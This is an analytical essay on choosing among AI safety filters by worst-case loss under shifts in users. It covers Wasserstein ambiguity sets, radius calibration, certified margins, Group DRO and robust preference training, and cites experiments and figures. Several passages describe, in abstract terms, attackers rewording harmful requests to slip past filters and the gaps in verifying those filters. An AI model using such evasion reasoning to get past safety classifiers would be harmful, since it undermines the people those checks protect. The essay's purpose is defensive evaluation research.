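The same problem arises with adversarial examples. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that the ranking of classifiers can depend heavily on the size of the change allowed and on the distance measure. It recommends comparing whole curves of error against size of change, not just the error at one size. Those curves take a lot of computation for large models.

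Some real classifiers rank differently by worst-case accuracy than by ordinary accuracy. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, estimated the worst case for ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They used the Wasserstein distance of order 1 and a radius of about 3% of the range of pixel brightness. The classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy, a standard network from 2016, fell from 94.78% to zero in the worst case. Another classifier, whose ordinary accuracy was about one percentage point lower at 93.68%, still got 28.53% right.

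Among the classifiers that kept some accuracy, the choice mattered far less. For eight of them, ranking by worst case instead of ordinary accuracy only swaps neighbours, and each swap gains less than one percentage point. Worst-case selection may therefore help most when the candidates include filters trained in quite different ways. But these results come from tiny changes to photographs, which have little in common with a product gaining new users, and text filters may not follow the same pattern.

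### When the company ranks filters by their training loss

Margins are hard to determine for a filter built on a language model, so a company might instead compute the worst case of the loss it trained its filters on. This loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Developers train on it because, unlike the number of mistakes, it changes smoothly as the model improves.

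Le and colleagues proved that this shortcut can select the wrong filter. They showed that a loss ranks classifiers in the same order as worst-case error, for every sample, every positive radius and every pair of classifiers, exactly when it is a fixed positive amount for each mistake, plus a constant that may depend on the correct label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition, because it gives a correct decision made with 51% confidence a much higher loss than one made with 99%.

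The disagreement can be extreme. Suppose everyone in the reference population sends the same harmful request. Filter E gives the correct label a probability of 50.1% for this request and for every possible rewording. It never makes a mistake, and its cross-entropy is always 0.691. Filter F gives the correct label 99.9%, except for one rewording, where it gives 49.9% and lets the request through. If the radius is large enough for 95% of users to switch to that rewording, F's worst-case error is 95%, but its worst-case cross-entropy is only

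0.95 × 0.695 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.660

F would therefore rank above E on worst-case cross-entropy, because E classifies everything correctly but only by a small margin, while F gets the rewording wrong by a small margin. Le and colleagues proved that such pairs exist at every positive radius, with a gap in worst-case error arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points.

Nobody would train a filter like E, and the evidence from real classifiers is milder. Le and colleagues compared one network with eight others on the full CIFAR-10 test set, and they describe one pair in which the classifier with the higher worst-case accuracy also had the higher worst-case cross-entropy. They found complete reversals between trained networks, in which one was always right and the other always wrong, but only by using single photographs chosen for the purpose. The two rankings may well agree for most candidates,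 but a company would have to compute both to find out.

The theorem also matters to a company that counts actual mistakes, because it applies only when every mistake adds the same loss, whatever the correct label. If a miss has a loss of 20 and an over-refusal has a loss of 1, the worst-case error rate is the wrong measure and can rank filters differently from the worst-case loss. The company has to select a filter using the losses it cares about, even if it used a more convenient loss for training.

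Le and colleagues still use smooth losses to guide the search for nearby mistakes. Their method first collects altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, then works out which of them the adversary should use, and for how many people, to cause the most mistakes within its budget. For one CIFAR-10 network, under the Wasserstein distance of order 2, an earlier method reduced accuracy to 46.7%. Allocating the budget better among the altered inputs found by that method's search reduced it to 31.4%, and replacing that search with Le and colleagues' own reduced it to 25.2%.

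A company comparing filters would therefore have to search equally hard for each one's mistakes, or it might choose a filter just because its mistakes are harder to find.

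## How should the set be chosen, and what guarantee follows?

Worst-case selection guarantees that, if the deployment population lies in the ambiguity set, the chosen filter's expected loss in use is at most the worst-case loss the company computed for it. This is because the worst case is the highest loss over all populations in the set, including the deployment population. Pourahmadi and colleagues attach the same condition to their robust yes-or-no policies.

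A company can't check in advance that the set contains the true population, because the new users haven't arrived yet. It can at best attach a probability to this. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, shows that if this probability is at least 95%, the computed worst case is a valid upper limit with at least the same probability. A company about to launch among Farsi speakers could centre the ball on a forecast of its future traffic instead of the sample of past requests, and an accurate forecast would let it choose a smaller radius.

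If the ball is large enough, the guarantee allows for the bias that comes from choosing a filter by its sample error, as well as for new users. The filter with the lowest error on a sample is usually partly lucky, so it tends to do worse in use even if the users stay the same. Kuhn and colleagues discuss this effect, the "optimizer's curse", in their 2019 tutorial. Suppose 20 filters each get 5% of requests wrong and make their mistakes independently. On a sample of 10,000 requests, the best of them would show an error rate of about 4.6% on average.

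All of this assumes the company has labelled its requests correctly. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) accept a similar limit in *Barrier Steering*. They steer a model's answers with safety classifiers on its internal activations, and their guarantees hold only if those classifiers capture the safety property the developers intended. The company must also decide which changes in requests count as small, how much change to allow, and how far each request is from a mistake.

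### Which changes should be cheap?

The ground cost determines which populations are close to the reference population. A natural choice for text is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent meaning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) similarly compares images by the distance between the activations just before a classifier's final layer, which reflect an image's content better than its pixels do.

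This works for training one classifier but not for comparing several. Each candidate filter has its own activations, so the same radius would describe a different set of populations for each. A developer could even double all of a filter's margins without changing its decisions, by doubling its activations and halving the weights applied to them. A company should therefore use a single embedding for all candidates.

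Harmful and legitimate requests can also be very close in any embedding. A question about defending a server against an attack may differ only slightly from one about carrying it out. If a harmful request and a harmless one are 0.05 apart, any filter that handles both correctly has a margin of at most 0.05 on each, because an attacker who used the harmless wording would get an answer, and a legitimate user who used the harmful wording would be refused. If the embedding contains many such pairs, all good filters will look fragile.

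Sometimes they are, since an attacker can pose as a defender. In other cases the embedding has missed a word that changes the meaning. Image researchers can limit how much each pixel changes and be fairly sure that the picture still shows the same thing. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open problem to find an equivalent neighbourhood for text that is both meaningful and practical to compute with.

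For a guarantee about user populations, the cost should reflect how likely users are to change in a given way. Translating a question into Farsi changes every word, but it should have a low cost if the company is about to launch in Farsi, as should a move from school to graduate chemistry if the company is selling to universities. One suggestion, not an established method, is that the company could test a proposed cost by checking whether the past changes that raised its filters' error rates most also had the highest costs. Seegmiller and Preum's similarity score would do badly on this test, since it was a poor predictor of how much a shift hurt their models.

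### Why a single budget fails

A ball that forbids changes of label, like Ho-Nguyen and Wright's, gives no guarantee if prevalence changes at all. As Jo and colleagues point out, the distance between the two populations is then infinite, so even a rise from 10 to 11 harmful requests in 10,000 would put the deployment population outside a ball of any radius. The surge in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 was such a change in prevalence.

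Even without a surge, a single budget for all requests works badly when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and an attacker can always reword it, at a ground cost of at most 1, so that the filter lets it through. Rewording every harmful request this way moves the population a distance of at most 0.001, so a ball of radius 0.001 contains a population in which the filter misses every attack. The same is true for any filter whose margins are at most 1.

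This can lead to a perverse choice of filter. Suppose a miss has a loss of 20 and an over-refusal a loss of 1. Consider two new filters, unrelated to the earlier C and D. Filter C misses 20% of harmful requests and over-refuses 0.1% of harmless ones, while filter D misses 10% and over-refuses 0.5%. If all margins are 1 and the radius is 0.001, the worst-case loss per request is about 0.021 for C and 0.025 for D. C has the lower loss because both filters miss everything in the worst case and C over-refuses less. D's better detection of harmful requests has almost no effect on the comparison.

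Assigning a finite distance to label changes doesn't help. The smallest change that adds an attacker keeps the wording of a harmless request and alters only the sender's intent. The filter already allows that wording, so every new attacker gets through, whichever filter the company has chosen. If changing a label counts as a distance of 1, a ball that includes a rise in prevalence from 0.1% to 0.5% needs a radius of 0.004. That is four times the radius the adversary needs to get all the existing attacks through.

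### A ball for each class and an interval for prevalence

The company can avoid these problems by using one ball for harmful requests, another for harmless requests, and a separate interval for prevalence. Let m* be the highest miss rate over the harmful ball and r* the highest over-refusal rate over the harmless ball. The worst-case loss is then

highest value, over prevalences p in the interval, of { p × M × m* + (1 − p) × R × r* }

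This formula is a derivation for filters, not a published result. It is exact because each ball has its own budget, so the adversary can maximize both error rates at once. The loss is linear in p, so the worst prevalence is always at one end of the interval. The upper end is worst whenever M × m* is greater than R × r*, which is usually the case when misses do serious harm.

Other fields already use sets like this. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives each arm of a clinical trial its own ball and radius when the trial reuses data from earlier trials. Jo and colleagues train image classifiers with a ball around each group of images. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) do the same with a financial dataset in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*. Both teams also let the adversary choose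 the size of each group.

In one test, Jo and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men were rare in the training data and none wore glasses, while all the blond men in the test data did. A method that guarded only against changes in group size was right on 59.8% of the group it did worst on. Adding the balls raised this to 72.1% and lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point. A single ball around all the data did poorly at a wide range of radii.

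However, a company should not let group sizes vary without limit. If prevalence can take any value, then in the worst case every request is harmful, and the loss is 4 for filter C and 2 for filter D. Refusing everything has a worst-case loss of 1, so it would be chosen over both filters. Jo and colleagues' general formula allows a limit on how far group sizes can change, but they drop it in their experiments because researchers in their field usually judge a classifier by its worst group.

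With an interval for prevalence, the choice between C and D depends on the upper end. The table gives losses per 10,000 requests.

| Populations allowed | Filter C | Filter D |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 0.1%, same requests | 50 | 70 |
| Prevalence up to 0.2%, same requests | 90 | 90 |
| Prevalence up to 0.5%, same requests | 210 | 150 |
| Prevalence up to 0.5%, harmful requests move by 0.05 on average | 260 | 400 |

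The last row assumes a margin of 1 for the harmful requests that C blocks and 0.2 for those that D blocks. With a radius of 0.05 for the harmful ball, C then misses another 5% of harmful requests and D another 25%. D is better if the company expects more attackers who write like the present ones, but C is better if it also expects attackers to reword their requests.

The company still has to choose the interval. Finding ten harmful requests in a random sample of 10,000 is consistent with a prevalence from about 0.05% to 0.18%. That range lies just below the point where C and D tie, so sampling error alone would not change the choice, but a doubling of attacks might change it. The count also excludes any harmful requests the reviewers failed to recognise.

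### Setting the radius from past changes

A company with good records could compare its traffic from one month to the next, separately for harmful and harmless requests, and set each radius large enough to have covered most past changes.

Guo makes this precise with split conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. If the next change is equally likely to take any rank among the past ones, the largest of 19 past changes has at least a 95% chance of being as large as the next. With nine past changes, the probability falls to 90%. A company that compares months would need more than a year and a half of records to reach 95%.

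The equal-ranks assumption is strong. It fails if traffic has a trend or if something new appears, such as cheap attack tools. Guo notes that other versions of the method handle drift, but their guarantees are different. The measured distances will also be somewhat too large, because even two random samples from the same population are some distance apart. This error makes the choice of radius more cautious.

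Guo tested calibrated sets on stock-ordering problems and investment portfolios. The sets were reliable in controlled settings but did not consistently lead to smaller radii or better decisions. With good calibration, a company can judge how far to trust its worst-case figure, but the filter it selects may be no better.

A new product has no past changes to measure, so its developer would have to simulate some. Jo and colleagues order the examples in each group by similarity, hold out one fifth of them from one end and then one fifth from the other, and train on the rest each time. They choose the radius that gives the best accuracy on the held-out examples of the rarest group. In one group of birds, the ordering put long beaks at one end and short beaks at the other. A company could do the same with harmful requests, perhaps separating crude attacks from sophisticated ones. The chosen radius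 works well on simulated changes, but the method doesn't show how likely the real change is to fall within that radius.

Jo and colleagues also make each group's radius proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in the group. With 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, the ball for harmful requests would have ten times the radius of the other. This makes sense as protection against errors from small samples, but it is a poor guide to which users will change most, since a company could have millions of examples from a group that is about to change completely.

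### Setting the radius from a tolerable change in harm

A company could also set the radius ε of Adjaho and Christensen's set to the largest change in the average effect of refusing that it wants to cover. A similar result holds for the average outcome without treatment, so a policymaker can set ε by comparing untreated people in the two populations.

Under the losses used for C and D, if prevalence rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the average effect of refusing increases by 0.004 × 21 = 0.084, so the set needs a radius of at least 0.084 to cover this surge.

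That figure is a minimum. A radius of 0.084 guarantees only that the set contains some population with the higher prevalence, which may not be the one that arrives. Two populations can have the same average effect and still be far apart, for example if one writes in a different language.

The same budget can also be far too large for changes in wording. Rewording all the harmful requests by a distance of 1 uses only 0.001 of it. The company would have to multiply distances in wording by more than 84 to stop the budget from letting every attack through. With separate balls and an interval for prevalence, the company would not have to convert wording into harm.

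When neither history nor a tolerable change is available to set the radius, it has to be assumed. In *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, the statistician assumes that the earlier data differ from the current data by at most a stated distance, then computes the largest bias that this allows. A company could publish its assumed radius next to the guarantee so that others could dispute the assumption.

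### Sampling error in many dimensions

A third way to set the radius is to cover sampling error, which much of the theory is about. The aim is to make the ball around the sample large enough to contain the population the sample came from. This does not protect against a change in users unless the company adds an allowance for one.

The required radius shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. Kuhn and colleagues report that it falls in proportion to n^(−1/d) for a sample of n points in d dimensions, when d is greater than 2. The decline is slow because turning the population into the sample means moving every possible request to one of the n sampled requests, and in many dimensions most possible requests are far from all of them. Halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data, or about 1,000 times as much in ten dimensions.

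Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions. With 10,000 requests and only 100 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is about 0.91, so even that many requests barely reduce the radius. Real text probably varies in fewer ways than its embedding allows, which would help, but Kuhn and colleagues show that no choice of n sample points can improve the general rate.

The guarantee doesn't require a ball that covers the whole population. Kuhn and colleagues say that coverage is sufficient but not necessary, and that a radius of about √(ln d / n) is enough under some smoothness conditions. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) credits Blanchet and co-authors with the first rule for choosing a radius that avoids the problem. Their rule aims for a confidence region around the best decision, and the radius shrinks as n^(−1/2). *Robust Distribution Learning with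 Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) objects that Blanchet and co-authors' result holds only in the limit of very large samples, and derives guarantees for finite ones.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) proves a similar result for training language models on human preferences while guarding against a change in whose preferences count. The squared error in the model's parameters falls roughly as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the amount of data, so ten times as many dimensions require only ten times as much data. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the data cover those features well.

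### Choosing among a fixed list of filters

A company choosing from a fixed list of K filters has an easier problem than any of these. By the dual formula, a filter's worst-case error depends on the population only through the distribution of the filter's margins. Each margin is a single number, however many dimensions the embedding has, so the company only needs to estimate K one-dimensional distributions.

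The following bound is a derivation from standard results. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the share of sampled requests with a margin below any cut-off can be from the true share. Applied to K filters at once, it shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every such share for every filter is accurate to within

√( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

The expectation in the dual formula, E[max(0, 1 − t × margin)], is the average of these shares over all cut-offs between 0 and 1/t. If every share is accurate to within a given amount, so are their average and the lowest value of the formula over t. The worst-case error is therefore accurate to within the same amount at every radius.

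With n = 10,000 requests, K = 20 filters and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(6.68 / 20,000), or about 1.8 percentage points. With 2,000 filters it rises only to about 2.4 points. The company can add this allowance to the computed worst case and use the radius only for changes in users. Since the bound holds at all radii at once, the company can also look at the worst case at every radius before choosing one.

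The bound assumes that the company did not train or tune the filters on the same sample and that the requests are independent. Real requests often aren't independent, since a few heavy users may send many similar ones, which makes the sample effectively smaller than it looks.

Rare events are a bigger problem because, with separate balls, the bound applies to each class on its own. A random sample of 10,000 requests at a prevalence of 0.1% contains only about ten harmful ones, so the bound on the miss rate is about 58 percentage points, which is useless. The company would have to collect harmful requests deliberately, and 1,000 of them would bring the bound down to about 6 points.

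The 1.8-point bound is more than three times filter D's over-refusal rate of 0.5%. Reducing the bound to 0.1 points would take more than three million harmless requests. The bound is this loose because the inequality allows the same error for a rate of 0.1% as for a rate of 50%. The standard error of a 0.1% rate on 10,000 requests is only about 0.03 points, so a company comparing good filters should use an inequality designed for small rates.

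### Found mistakes and proven margins

Everything so far assumes that the company knows the margins. If it has to estimate them by searching for nearby mistakes, the estimates can be far off. Suppose it finds a way past the filter at a distance of 0.5 from each blocked request, when the nearest is at 0.1. If the harmful ball has a radius of 0.05, the company would expect the miss rate to rise by 10 percentage points, but it could rise by 50.

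The guarantee requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but a search gives only a lower bound. Kuhn and colleagues make the same point about any method that examines only some of the populations in the ball. Konti and colleagues know of no practical exact method for neural networks, so they also use a search, which follows the gradient of the loss towards inputs with higher loss.

A certificate is a proof that a filter makes no mistake within some distance of a request, so the true margin is at least that distance. For example, if a filter's score changes by at most 2 per unit of ground cost, a blocked request that scores 0.3 above the threshold has a margin of at least 0.15. Using 0.15 in place of the unknown margin is safe because it can only overstate the worst case. However, it is hard to prove a useful limit on how fast the score changes. According to Kezins and colleagues, the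 approximations in existing methods accumulate across the layers of a large language model, leaving limits too loose to be informative.

Kezins and colleagues therefore verify only a filter's final step, which turns the last layer of activations into a score. They describe their May 2026 paper as the first formal safety analysis of such filters. After training three filters, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, they recorded the activations produced by 10,000 toxic texts from a public dataset and drew boxes around those activations. The final step is simple enough that they could calculate the lowest score anywhere in a box exactly. If that score is above the threshold, the filter would block everything in the box.

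None of the three filters passed, whether the team used one large box or several smaller ones. The paper presents this as proof of "safety holes", but the large-box result is less informative than it sounds. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored far below the thresholds, as low as 0.003 against a threshold of 0.80 for the Llama filter. A filter is bound to fail on any box that contains a text it misses, and an ordinary test would have found the same misses.

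The team also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic activations and calculated how much of each distribution the filter would block at two thresholds. One was chosen to balance the two kinds of error, and the other was lower and caught all the toxic texts in a test set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. The last two columns of the table follow from the precision and recall the paper reports on that test set.

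| Filter | Toxic distribution blocked, balanced threshold | Toxic distribution blocked, lower threshold | Harmless texts blocked, balanced threshold | Harmless texts blocked, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 6 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 25 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 3 | 3 |

The two thresholds are the same for Llama. BERT's 100% looks much less impressive given that it also blocked 59 harmless texts. The percentages also depend on how well the bell curves fit. The Llama filter caught every toxic text in the test set, but its calculated percentage is only 80%.

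Even if a filter passed, its certificate would be narrow. The certificate would cover toxicity but not, for instance, help with weapons, because the team built the boxes only from toxic texts. It might cover little new toxicity, since only 23% of unseen toxic texts fell inside the large box for Llama. It would not cover over-refusal. Most importantly for worst-case selection, it would not show how far users must change their wording to leave the box, because that depends on all the layers the team left out.

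For filters built on language models, a company can currently compute a worst case over the mistakes it has found, but not a proven upper limit.

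## Does worst-case selection do better in tests?

Even without a proven upper limit on the loss, worst-case selection would be worth using if the filters it picked did better with new users. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would choose one safety filter by its Wasserstein worst case and another by its average, then compare them on a population that played no part in either choice. The indirect evidence comes from other selection rules and from models trained for a worst case rather than selected by one.

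### What choosing by the average costs

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much harm a company risks by choosing a model on past requests. They used published results for 44 language models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories from the HELM Safety benchmark. They split the requests into five parts, picked the model with the lowest rate of harmful answers on four parts, and compared it on the fifth with the model that did best there. The difference between the two models' rates on the fifth part is the added harm from choosing without the test labels.

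With a random split of the requests, the gap was between 0.003 and 0.030, or at most 3 extra harmful answers per 100 requests. When the fifth part contained only categories absent from the other four, the gap was between 0.045 and 0.113. In each range, the low figure is for choosing between two models and the high figure is for choosing among all 44.

The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The figure of 0.113 comes from treating an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges flagged it. With one of those judges alone, the figure was 0.012. About a quarter of the requests concern copyright, and excluding them reduces the difference between the two kinds of split, for pairs of models, from 4.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison of pairs on six other sets of safety tests, and the result passed their preregistered statistical test on only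 three of the seven sets.

The failure of average-case selection here doesn't show that worst-case selection would have succeeded. Bhatti and Vaddina did not compute a Wasserstein worst case, and the comparison is with the best model in hindsight, which no rule can reliably find beforehand. A worst-case rule would have had the same past requests to work with and might have picked the same model or a worse one. The gap is only an upper limit on the harm that a rule for choosing a single model could remove.

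One result hints that the selection rule matters. Bhatti and Vaddina also trained a predictor of each model's harmfulness from the text of the requests. With all 44 models available, choosing by average predicted harm instead of average recorded harm cut the rate on the held-out categories from 11.3% to 8.2%. But the two rules led to different choices in only two of the five splits, and both minimise an average rather than a worst case.

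A company that chose a model only by its harm rate would also get more over-refusals. The model with the lowest harm rate of the 44 refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A worst-case rule that counted only misses would probably select such a model too.

### Choosing by the worst group or class

A simpler kind of worst-case selection uses named groups instead of a distance. The developer labels groups in the evaluation data, such as toxic comments that mention a religion, and picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on its worst group. This guards against every mix of those groups, because accuracy on a mix can't be lower than accuracy on its worst group.

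*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using more than 10,000 trained models. Selecting models by average accuracy could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 20%. Selecting by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

This is better evidence than the HELM result because it compares selection rules that a company could use. However, for most of the datasets the same groups appeared in the selection data and the test data, so it is unsurprising that a rule aimed at the worst group does well on that group. A population missing from the selection data is a harder problem, and Yang and colleagues found that existing training methods helped with only some types of shift.

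Worst-class accuracy would also be a crude rule for filters. It compares them by the larger of their miss rate and over-refusal rate, and ignores prevalence and how serious each error is. In the earlier prevalence example, it would always select filter A, even when harmful requests are so rare that A's expected loss is more than three times filter B's. A company would have to weight the two error rates before comparing them.

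Worst-group selection also has a statistical weakness, because the worst group is often small. If a filter is right on 60% of a group and the sample contains 50 requests from it, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The lowest of many such estimates is low partly by chance. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst group varied between evaluations. With a separate threshold for each group, the group that most often came last did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with 25% for an even split among four groups.

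### Training for the worst group

Developers can also train a filter for its worst group. The standard method, Group DRO, gives each group a weight. After each batch of training examples, it multiplies the weight by

exp(η × loss on that group)

where η is a small step size. Groups with high losses gain weight relative to the others, so training increasingly concentrates on them.

Researchers often test worst-case selection on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. It is part of *WILDS*, a 2021 collection of datasets in which the test population differs from the training population. At the time, models did worse on the shifted data than on familiar data, and methods designed for such shifts did not close the gap. CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims.

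In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training on it. They used a simple linear classifier on short word sequences, so that only the training objective differed.

| What training minimises | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Average loss over the worst share of comments | 83.5% | 23.0% |
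| Worst case when any comment can be reweighted (Pearson) | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Worst named group (Group DRO) | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Worst named group, plus a share of arbitrary comments | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Restricting the adversary to named groups roughly doubled worst-group accuracy compared with letting it reweight any comment. This fits Hu and colleagues' argument for making the adversary reweight whole groups. The team's own method, in the last row, also assumes that a small share of future comments could be anything within the normal range of the data. It did better than Group DRO on both measures.

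The 2.2% figure makes ordinary training look worse than it needs to. Toxic comments are rare in this dataset, so a classifier that called nearly everything harmless would get a similar pair of scores. A company would respond by lowering the threshold for calling a comment toxic, a much easier remedy that the comparison leaves out.

Group DRO also performs poorly with labelling errors, which are common in safety data. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell from 69.0% to 50.1% as the share of wrong labels rose. The accuracy of a rival method, which reweights examples without using group labels in training, fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%. Group DRO probably lost more accuracy because mislabelled examples have high losses, and a method that concentrates on high losses learns too much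 from them.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the same kind of comments. Group DRO made the model better at ranking harmless comments that mention an identity below toxic comments that don't. For harmless comments mentioning white people, the chance of a correct ranking rose from 78% to 87%.

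But filters use a threshold to make decisions, and at a fixed threshold much of the benefit disappeared. The error rate was higher on comments mentioning white people than on comments mentioning no identity, by 19.9 percentage points with ordinary training and 20.5 points with Group DRO. For comments mentioning gay people, Group DRO narrowed the gap from 16.5 to 13.7 points.

Group DRO also made the scores less useful for deciding what to escalate. After ordinary training, setting aside the 30% of comments the model was least certain about cut the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. After Group DRO, setting aside uncertain comments raised the error rate on the rest. A company that sends uncertain cases to a human or a larger classifier could therefore end up with a worse system, even if the filter alone did better on its worst group.

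### Preference training with a Wasserstein set

The Wasserstein worst case has been tested more in preference training, which teaches a language model to give answers people prefer. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other, measured against a reference copy of the model.

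*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of direct preference optimisation that minimise the loss on the worst population within a set distance of the training data. One version measures that distance with the Wasserstein distance and the other with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both use approximations because exact solutions would take too much computing.

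The Wasserstein version minimises

DPO loss + ρ × √(average squared gradient of the loss)

where ρ acts as the radius. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises when a training example changes slightly. If it is steep, an adversary can do a lot of damage with a small move, so the penalty favours models whose loss changes slowly. The Kullback–Leibler version instead gives each example a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ). An example whose loss is higher by τ gets about 2.7 times the weight.

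The theorem behind the gradient penalty assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. Such a radius would suit protection against sampling error, but it gives little reason to expect protection against a large change in users. Experiments are needed to find out whether the penalty helps in that case.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on preferences for text that expressed mostly fear, then gradually shifted the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training ones and got much worse as they moved away, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. They also trained a model on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five qualities, three of which were not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

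The team also trained three of Meta's Llama models and ran them on a public set of six ability tests. The table shows results for three of those tests. Where the team tried two settings of a robust method, the table shows the setting that scored better on following instructions.

| Model size and training | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
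| 1 billion, Wasserstein | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 1 billion, Kullback–Leibler | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, Wasserstein | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, Kullback–Leibler | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion, Kullback–Leibler | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The robust versions followed instructions better at every size, but the largest model did worse in multistep reasoning. The Wasserstein version had smaller gains, and the team lacked the computing power to run it on the largest model. Oddly, the largest model did worse in mathematics than the smallest after DPO. Ordinary training may have damaged it, in which case part of the robust version's advantage is that it did less damage.

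A follow-up by Sahu and Wells comes closer to testing a change of population. They trained Llama models on one collection of prompts and tested them on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences they had kept out of training. A "win" is a pair of answers for which training moved the model further towards the one people preferred. It doesn't mean anyone judged the model's own answers to be better.

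With DPO, the smaller model won 72.1% of pairs and the larger won 72.9%. The Wasserstein version raised these to 73.5% and 74.2%, but the margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the gains could be due to chance. Sahu and Wells got better results by combining robustness with REBEL, a method that fits the difference in reward between two answers. On the larger model, REBEL alone won 75.0% of pairs, compared with 76.9% for its Wasserstein version, 77.3% for its Kullback–Leibler version and 78.0% for its Pearson version.

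The Wasserstein version ranked last among the robust versions in every such comparison on HH-RLHF. These experiments provide no evidence that its ability to include unseen examples helped.

These results are also hard to apply to choosing a filter. A gradient penalty changes how a model learns, so it may help simply by preventing overfitting. A company choosing among finished filters would not get that benefit, because choosing a filter does not change it.

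### The shifts that robust methods miss

Worst-case training has a poor record on naturally occurring changes. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied five tabular datasets, comparing populations that differed in time, place or demographic group. Models did significantly worse when moved from one population to the other in 169 pairs. In about 80% of these pairs, the main cause was that people with the same recorded characteristics had different outcomes in the two populations.

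For a filter, the equivalent is the same text becoming more or less harmful because a different mix of people sends it or the company has rewritten its rules. Worst-case selection can't be expected to help much here, since under Adjaho and Christensen's assumptions it picks the same filter as average-case selection. A company would need new labels, or information about the sender that the text does not contain.

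*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that earlier research found Pearson, Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein methods ineffective against real shifts in tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) concluded that improving accuracy on familiar data was likely to improve accuracy on shifted data too. If safety classifiers behave the same way, the candidate with the best average performance will often be a good choice for new users as well.

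Results from tables of personal records may not apply to free text. The two have little in common, and rewording, which a Wasserstein set describes well, has no obvious counterpart in tables. The results still suggest that a fair test of worst-case selection should use shifts that really happened, because researchers who invent a shift can easily choose one that suits their method.

### A test that would settle it

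A direct test would need a fixed list of perhaps 20 filters, trained in quite different ways, and about 20 populations of real requests, each from a different language, field or type of customer. Existing benchmarks could supply some of these populations. *Poly-Guard* (2025) sorts test cases by the published safety policies of different platforms and industries. On its Instagram cases, filters averaged 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, where 1 is perfect. Populations that differ this much would be a serious test, much like Fomin's practice of holding out one dataset at a time.

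The researchers would set one population aside and use the other 19 to choose a filter in three ways:

- by the lowest average loss over all 19
- by the lowest loss on the worst of the 19
- by the lowest Wasserstein worst case around the 19 combined

They would then count misses and over-refusals on the population they had set aside, and repeat the test with each of the other populations set aside in turn. They should report the two errors separately as well as the total loss, because a rule could cut misses just by choosing filters that refuse more.

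The researchers would have to fix the weights given to each type of error, the range of prevalence and the radii before looking at the results. They could set the radii by measuring how far each of the 19 populations lies from the rest, separately for harmful and harmless requests, and taking the largest distance. If they tried many radii and reported the best, the Wasserstein rule would have an advantage that no company could reproduce.

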